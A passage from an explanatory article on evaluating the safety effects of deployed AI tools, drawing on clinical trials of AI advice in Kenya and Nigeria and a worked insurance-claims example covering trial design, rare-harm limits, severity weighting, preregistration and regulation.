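For 59 patients, academic physicians also rated both plans, using only the written records and test results. Two academics reviewed each patient. The table compares their ratings with those of the treating physicians for the same patients, with approximate 95% intervals:

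| Judgment | Academics, original plan | Academics, change with AI | Treating physicians, original plan | Treating physicians, change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error | 63.4% | −15.8 points (−24 to −7) | 93.2% | −3.6 points (−13 to +6) |
| Risks short-term harm | 50.0% | −12.5 points (−21 to −4) | 90.5% | −5.0 points (−17 to +7) |
| Risks long-term harm | 20.1% | −8.4 points (−13 to −3) | 47.1% | −6.5 points (−14 to +1) |

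The academics saw a clear improvement and the treating physicians did not, but this doesn't prove that the two groups judged the AI differently. If their ratings were independent, the gap of 12.2 points in the first row would have an interval from about −1 to 25 points, which includes zero. For long-term harm, the two groups' estimates are nearly the same and differ mainly in precision, with the treating physicians' estimate being less precise.

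The choice of patients also affects the comparison. Abaluck and colleagues picked these 59 patients because the treating physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had rated the two plans very differently, so the results don't show how the academics would have rated the other plans. This selection helps to explain why treating physicians found errors in 93.2% of these original plans. A plan with several errors still counts as containing an error after the AI helps to fix one. The academics saw fewer errors to begin with, so in their ratings a single correction may more often have left a plan with none.

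### Weighing the explanations

The results may differ because AI advice improves notes more than care. At Penda, the largest reduction was in history errors, which depend heavily on what clinicians write down. In the trial, ratings of the notes improved, but prescribing for fever and diagnoses of high blood pressure did not. In Nigeria, the treating physicians, who didn't have to rely on the health workers' notes, saw little change.

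This explanation probably accounts for only part of the difference. Penda's reviewers also found fewer wrong main diagnoses, which better documentation would not fully explain. And the academics in Nigeria rated plans that included prescriptions and tests, not just descriptions of the patient.

The academics, who had four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine, may instead have recognised benefits that the treating physicians missed. When Abaluck and colleagues read the cases, much of the disagreement seemed to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academics valued the AI's advice more than the treating physicians did. Untreated high blood pressure can cause a stroke years later, even if the patient came in for an unrelated problem.

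But the treating physicians may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep taking the medicine, and they may have shared the clinics' priorities. The AI's instructions described high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of a severe heart condition, but in the study's printed example, the AI put the patient's blood pressure first. The two groups of physicians may therefore have agreed about the facts but disagreed about what the visit was for. Seeing the patient gives a physician more information, but it doesn't settle that disagreement. A physician who rates plans against their own treatment may also mark down a good suggestion they had not considered.

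Missing information in the health workers' notes explains only a little of the difference between the AI's suggestions and the physician's plan. When the researchers gave the AI the physician's description of each patient instead of the health worker's, while keeping the health worker's plan, its suggestions about tests moved somewhat closer to what the physician had done. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have taken the plan further from the physician's. The health workers also did little to filter out such suggestions. They followed about a third of all suggestions, and 58% of those brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 53% of all suggestions.

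For the Kenyan trial, the strongest explanation is that treatment failure was too rare to reveal a realistic benefit. Suppose AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 12.7%, as in the rollout. Even if every treatment failure came from such an error, and all errors were equally risky, the failure rate would fall only from 2.0% to

2.0 × (1 − 0.127) = 1.75%

If an error only doubled the risk of failure, the rate would fall to about 1.9%, or one fewer failure per 1,000 patients. Detecting effects that small would take well over 100,000 patients. The trial was designed to detect a fall from 2% to 1%.

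The same calculation is a reason for caution about the adjusted estimate of 23% lower odds, which is a larger reduction than the one measured in treatment errors during the rollout. The tool may have been especially good at preventing the most dangerous errors, or the estimate may be too high by chance.

Fourteen days is also too short to observe some benefits, such as those of treating high blood pressure. The trial therefore provides little evidence either way on whether reducing process errors helps patients, so a clinic can't convert the rollout's 12.7% into a number of patients who recovered.

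The studies also tested different deployments. Penda developed its alerts with its own clinicians over several versions and coached the clinicians to respond to them during the rollout. The Nigerian health workers received a prototype built on a different model and had less training than Penda's clinical officers. Penda's results may therefore reflect a more useful tool as well as a more generous way of measuring errors. To separate the two, physicians would have to re-examine a random sample of Penda's patients from both groups soon after their visits, without knowing which patients' clinicians had the tool.

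## What makes post-deployment safety evidence credible

Agweyu and colleagues write in the abstract of their Kenyan trial that AI assistance "was safe", but in the discussion they warn that the absence of observed differences is not evidence that the two groups were equally safe. These statements are compatible only if "safe" means that reviewers saw no sign of harm, which is much weaker than showing that the tool caused no harm.

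The claim that a deployment made the work safer is stronger still. It depends on five premises:

1. The error measure meant the same thing throughout.
2. The comparison shows what would have happened without the model.
3. The results include every eligible case.
4. The checks would have revealed the harms that matter.
5. The result still holds for the model now in use.

All five have to be true. Randomisation ensures the second, but a randomised trial can still produce the wrong result if reviewers are more lenient towards AI-written work.

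### Objections and replies

Keeping the same definition of an error after deployment can mislead, because the old definition leaves out new kinds of mistake, such as invented policy clauses. The claims office can avoid this by using customer outcomes, such as receiving the wrong amount, as its main measure. This covers both invented clauses and typing mistakes that change the payment. However, some errors will be counted late, because an underpaid customer may take months to complain.

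Any comparison without randomisation rests on an assumption that no data can confirm. Different designs rest on different assumptions, however, so a result is more credible when several designs agree on its direction. For the claims office, the interrupted time series, difference-in-differences and the controlled time series all gave a reduction of between 0.3 and 0.5 points. But all three use the same recorded errors, so any fault in the recording would affect all three estimates.

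Counting every eligible case is difficult even in a good trial. Agweyu and colleagues excluded 560 patients seen by more than one clinical officer. Some patients saw a second officer for a follow-up review, so the excluded group may have been more likely than others to have had a treatment failure. The trial recorded only 196 failures in total, so these exclusions could have affected the result. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the group without it. Depending on how those 90 patients fared, the raw failure rate with the tool could have been anywhere from 0.5 percentage points lower to 1.4 points higher than without it, though those extremes are unlikely. Reporting every exclusion and calculating this range lets readers judge how much the missing cases could matter.

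The fourth premise is vulnerable because organisations mostly look for harms they already know about. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that patients experience a faulty AI device as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about their care, and that these burdens rarely appear in traditional reports, according to MedTech Dive. A clinic can find some of them by asking a random sample of patients in both groups what happened afterwards. For harms too rare to appear in the sample, the clinic can only report how large an increase it might have missed.

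Finally, the model may have changed since the study. Agweyu and colleagues tested a tool built on a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and the journal accepted their article in June 2026, more than ten months after they enrolled the last patient. They describe their results as a benchmark for that time, not a fixed estimate. Artsi and colleagues call it version lag when newer models arrive before anyone has deployed or evaluated the old ones. In the study of an AI interviewer, an evaluation stayed useful for only about five weeks.

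A newer model is probably more accurate, but it may not reduce errors in the finished work. Instead of running a new trial for every version, the organisation can run each one on a fixed set of old cases before release to catch large changes in output, and keep a permanent holdout to measure the current effect.

### Harms too rare to appear in a study

Suppose the claims office worries most about wrongly stopping a payment that a customer needs for medical care. It examines 3,000 claims handled with the model and finds no such mistake. If the true rate is p and the claims are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce this result 5% of the time is the solution of

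(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is p = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call the general result the rule of three: after no events in n cases, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/n. At 10,000 claims a month, the clean sample is therefore compatible with ten wrongly stopped payments every month.

The limit is higher if reviewers miss some of the mistakes. With a detection rate of 30%, it becomes

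3 / (3,000 × 0.30) = 1 in 300

The rule also assumes that future claims will resemble the sample. A model could mishandle every claim under one unusual type of policy, and a sample with no such claims would not reveal it.

The office can learn more from the same amount of work by choosing which claims to examine. If 5% of claims involve payments for care, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 150 of them, and finding no mistakes puts an upper limit of 1 in 50 on the error rate among care claims. If the office instead examines 3,000 care claims and finds no mistakes, the limit falls to 1 in 1,000 care claims, which is 1 in 20,000 of all claims.

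Finding no mistakes doesn't show that the model is better than people, either. If handlers wrongly stopped a payment once in 5,000 claims, they would still have a 55% chance of making no such mistakes in 3,000 claims. Detecting an increase takes far more data. For an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 in 1,000, a trial needs about 23,500 independent cases in each group. For a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000, it needs about 235,000. This is why Agweyu and colleagues estimate that studying rare outcomes would take over 100,000 patients.

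### Non-inferiority: showing that a model is not much worse

In the Kenyan trial, 14 patients in the group with the tool died or were hospitalized, compared with 17 in the group without it. The adjusted odds of these outcomes were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 70% lower to 94% higher. The difference is not statistically significant, and the trial does not rule out either a large benefit or a near-doubling of the odds of serious harm.

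Independent reviewers judged that the tool had caused none of the serious events. Such reviews can catch obvious failures, but to decide whether the tool caused a particular death, a reviewer has to guess what would have happened without it. Harm is especially hard to recognise when the tool failed to prompt a test that an unaided clinician might have ordered.

A non-inferiority test requires evidence that any increase in harm is small. The organisation first chooses a margin, which is the largest increase it would accept. It can then call the model non-inferior only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase lies below the margin. Suppose handlers make serious errors on 0.50% of claims, and the office sets a margin of 0.10 percentage points, or one extra serious error per 1,000 claims. If the claims are independent, the possible results include:

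| Claims in each group | Estimated increase (points) | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | −0.20 to +0.20 | No significant difference, but non-inferiority not shown |
| 80,000 | 0 | −0.07 to +0.07 | Non-inferior |
| 250,000 | +0.05 | +0.01 to +0.09 | Significantly worse, but non-inferior |

The last result means that the model increases the number of serious errors, but by less than the office had decided to tolerate in return for the model's benefits. Statistics can't show whether that decision was right, because that depends on the benefits and on who bears the harm.

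The office has to choose the non-inferiority margin before it sees the results. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect lay between 13 fewer treatment failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients. If they had set a margin of 2 additional failures per 1,000 in advance, they could have called the tool non-inferior for treatment failure. Choosing that margin now would prove little, because anyone can pick a margin to fit a known result.

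Low use of the model and spillover into the control group make the two groups in a trial more alike. At Penda, for example, a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the control group access to the tool. A benefit found despite this dilution is more convincing, but in a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show no extra harm, dilution makes a harmful tool more likely to pass. Such a trial should therefore also report results for cases where staff actually used the model, even though that comparison is subject to selection bias.

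### Fewer errors but more harm

A model can reduce total errors while increasing serious ones. It may fix spelling and missing fields on thousands of insurance claims but misread one policy clause the same way every time. Handlers who misread a clause usually do so independently, so a colleague has a chance of noticing. Advice that is usually good can also contain a few dangerous suggestions. Kenyan experts reviewed 1,000 red-alert outputs and rated 31 as somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 as unsafe and inappropriate.

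Suppose the claims office's recorded errors, per 10,000 claims, break down as follows:

| Severity | Example | Month 12 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Wrong address on a letter | 300 | 210 |
| Moderate | Wrong amount, later corrected | 105 | 80 |
| Severe | Payment for medical care wrongly stopped | 5 | 10 |
| All | | 410 | 300 |

Let a minor error count as 1, a moderate one as 10 and a severe one as w. The weighted total changes by

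(210 − 300) + 10 × (80 − 105) + w × (10 − 5) = −340 + 5w

The two months have equal totals when w is 68, the break-even value. With a weight of 50, the total falls from 1,600 to 1,510 and the work looks 6% safer, but with a weight of 100 it rises from 1,850 to 2,010 and the work looks 9% less safe. The office should set its weights before the deployment, preferably with customers' help, and publish the break-even value so that people who disagree with the weights can draw their own conclusions.

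Weighting also makes the result less certain. The unweighted fall of 110 errors has a 95% margin of about 52. With a weight of 100 for severe errors, the weighted rise of 160 has a margin of about 800, because nearly 90% of the variance comes from 15 severe errors. The office has good evidence that its recorded errors fell, but almost none about whether total harm rose or fell. It should report the three categories separately as well as the weighted total. Artsi and colleagues recommend a severity-weighted index, but found that published studies of deployed language models rarely use one.

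### Preregistration and independent outcomes

Analysts have many choices that can turn an unclear result into a favourable one. If the office tests ten independent measures and the model affects none of them, the chance of at least one statistically significant improvement is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 22%

Preregistration means publishing the main outcome, the eligible cases, the phase-in period, the margin and the method of analysis before seeing the results. The plan should also state what result would lead the organisation to withdraw the model.

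A trial's plan also needs to cover unfavourable results. Agweyu and colleagues registered their trial and its main outcome, but they also tested many secondary outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. Officers with the tool classified 50% of eligible patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 54% without it, a statistically significant difference. They suggest that the tool may have identified some of these patients as already having diabetes. It may instead have led officers to miss people at risk, or the difference may be due to chance. The result would have been easier to interpret if the plan had named this outcome and specified which direction counted as harm.

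Independence matters most when outcomes depend on human judgment. The staff who bought the model, its vendor and the workers it assists all have reasons to see improvement. Using outside reviewers who don't know which cases involved the model removes much of this bias, but it can't fix a poor comparison, such as a before-and-after count.

### Why incident counts cannot show a trend

An incident report is an account of a particular failure, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice. The number of reports depends on more than how often systems fail:

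reports = cases handled × true rate of incidents × share of incidents reported

Readers can't tell from a count of incident reports whether a model has become safer or more dangerous unless they also know how many cases it handled and what share of incidents people reported. Suppose a model handles 1 million cases in its first year and 4 million in its second, while reports rise from 20 to 60. Reports per million cases have fallen from 20 to 15. But if the share of incidents that people report has also fallen, from 40% to 20%, the true rate has risen from 50 to 75 incidents per million cases.

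Public incident databases usually lack both. Rao, Keller and colleagues note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026) that each database uses its own criteria. Their report comes from NIST, the US standards agency, and draws on 87 papers and three workshops. One workshop participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Others did not know where to report problems with a model's behaviour, as opposed to ordinary security flaws. Incident reports are still useful for discovering what can go wrong, since a single well-documented case can be enough to justify a fix.

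New reporting laws will make incident trends harder to interpret at first, because reports will rise even if incidents don't. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours starting in January 2027. Both laws target catastrophic risks, so developers would not normally have to report a wrong insurance decision or a missed diagnosis.

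### What regulators ask for in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor the systems' performance after sale and report serious incidents. A 2026 amendment delayed much of the law. According to the European Parliament, obligations on high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for safety components of products that EU law already regulates. However, Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such laws, lists duties on monitoring and incident reporting as in force since 2 August 2026, so providers need to check which date applies to their system.

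The US FDA has so far asked questions about generative AI but not set rules for it. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked how organisations measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use. It explained that tests on old data and fixed benchmarks are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, goes further but is not guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) estimates that formal policy could take several months or years.

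Under the FDA's paper, the evidence needed would increase with how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Developers would first test the device on benchmarks and then confirm its performance in one of five ways. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* lists these in order of increasing rigour: tests on past cases, shadow deployment, standardised patient interactions, clinicians' judgments and prospective studies. Of these, only a prospective study with a comparison group could measure the effect of deployment. After approval, the options include repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples and watching for drift.

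NIST has described the problem but has not prescribed a solution. Rao and colleagues found no agreed standards for monitoring deployed AI, and workshop participants said it was often unclear what to measure. One participant called the uncertainty of monitoring results "underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

Most post-deployment monitoring checks whether a system still performs as intended. A model can pass all of these checks while the finished work gets worse, for example because staff have stopped reading its drafts. An organisation may therefore meet its monitoring duties and still have no evidence that the model made its work safer.

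### Trials first, or monitored rollouts?

One reason to run a randomised trial before wide use is that once everybody has the model, no comparison group remains and staff may be out of practice at working without it. An organisation that skips the trial may therefore never learn the model's effect. Trials can also temper encouraging results, as at Penda, where notes improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall.

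Trials can also be quick. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled all their patients in 12 weeks, and most of the delay before publication came after enrolment. Artsi and colleagues' review includes another trial in live care, which randomised 2,164 outpatients to nurses working alone or with a language model. Agweyu and colleagues call for larger studies, and Artsi and colleagues call for prospective validation at several sites. Neither group says that clinics must wait for the results, as they would with a new drug.

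Supporters of monitored rollouts reply that trials often evaluate outdated models and are too small to detect rare harms, which appear only in wide use. If a model would lower the claims office's error rate by 0.5 percentage points, waiting six months for a trial means 300 avoidable errors. Results also vary between sites, and *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* argues that repeated local monitoring after approval should be central.

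According to 24x7, the American Hospital Association suggests that detailed monitoring plans could speed up clearance. The FDA has asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools.

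That exchange works only if somebody does the monitoring. In responses to the FDA's 2025 request for comment, summarised by MedTech Dive, hospitals and surgeons wanted manufacturers to be responsible for it, and the hospital association said some hospitals lack the staff. The device makers' group AdvaMed opposed "duplicative or prescriptive" new requirements. Another manufacturers' association argued that locked models, which don't change by themselves, may need no monitoring after sale, but changes in patients, staff and habits can alter a locked model's error rate.

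An organisation can resolve much of the disagreement by randomising the rollout. If the teams can't all start at once, choosing their order at random adds little or no delay, and a holdout group that continues without the model keeps the comparison current. The organisation can use the randomised comparison to measure common errors and monitor the whole rollout for rare ones. A trial before wide use is still worth the delay when a mistake could be severe and hard to reverse, or when the model acts without a person checking each decision. For a tool that drafts routine letters, a randomised rollout with good checks is enough.

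### What each grade of evidence permits one to say

The grades below run from weakest to strongest. Each grade from the second row on applies only if the organisation has kept the same definition of an error, used comparable reviewers and counted every eligible case. Without those conditions, even a randomised rollout can show only that the model changed the recorded error rate.

| Evidence | What one can say |
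|---|---|
| Uncontrolled before-and-after count | "We recorded fewer errors after the deployment." |
| Before-and-after comparison, with blinded reviewers scoring both periods together | "The finished work contained fewer errors, for whatever reason." |
| Interrupted time series with a long history and a start date fixed in advance | "Errors fell below their earlier trend when the model arrived, and we know of no other change that explains it." |
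| Difference-in-differences or a staggered rollout, with a stated limit on violations of parallel trends | "The deployment probably reduced errors, unless the groups would have diverged by more than this amount anyway." |
| Randomised rollout analysed by intention-to-treat | "Giving staff this model reduced these errors in this workflow." |
| Preregistered randomised rollout with independent, blinded outcomes and nearly complete follow-up | "Giving staff this model reduced these errors, and neither our choice of analysis nor our own judgment of the results is likely to explain it." |

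Claims about serious harm need separate evidence for each grade of harm. If a randomised rollout meets a margin set in advance, the organisation can say that the model did not increase a named harm by more than that margin. If the organisation has only a sample with no events, it can use the rule of three to give an upper limit on the rate of that harm, adjusted for the detection rate. Either claim applies to the model now running only if the results come from the current version.
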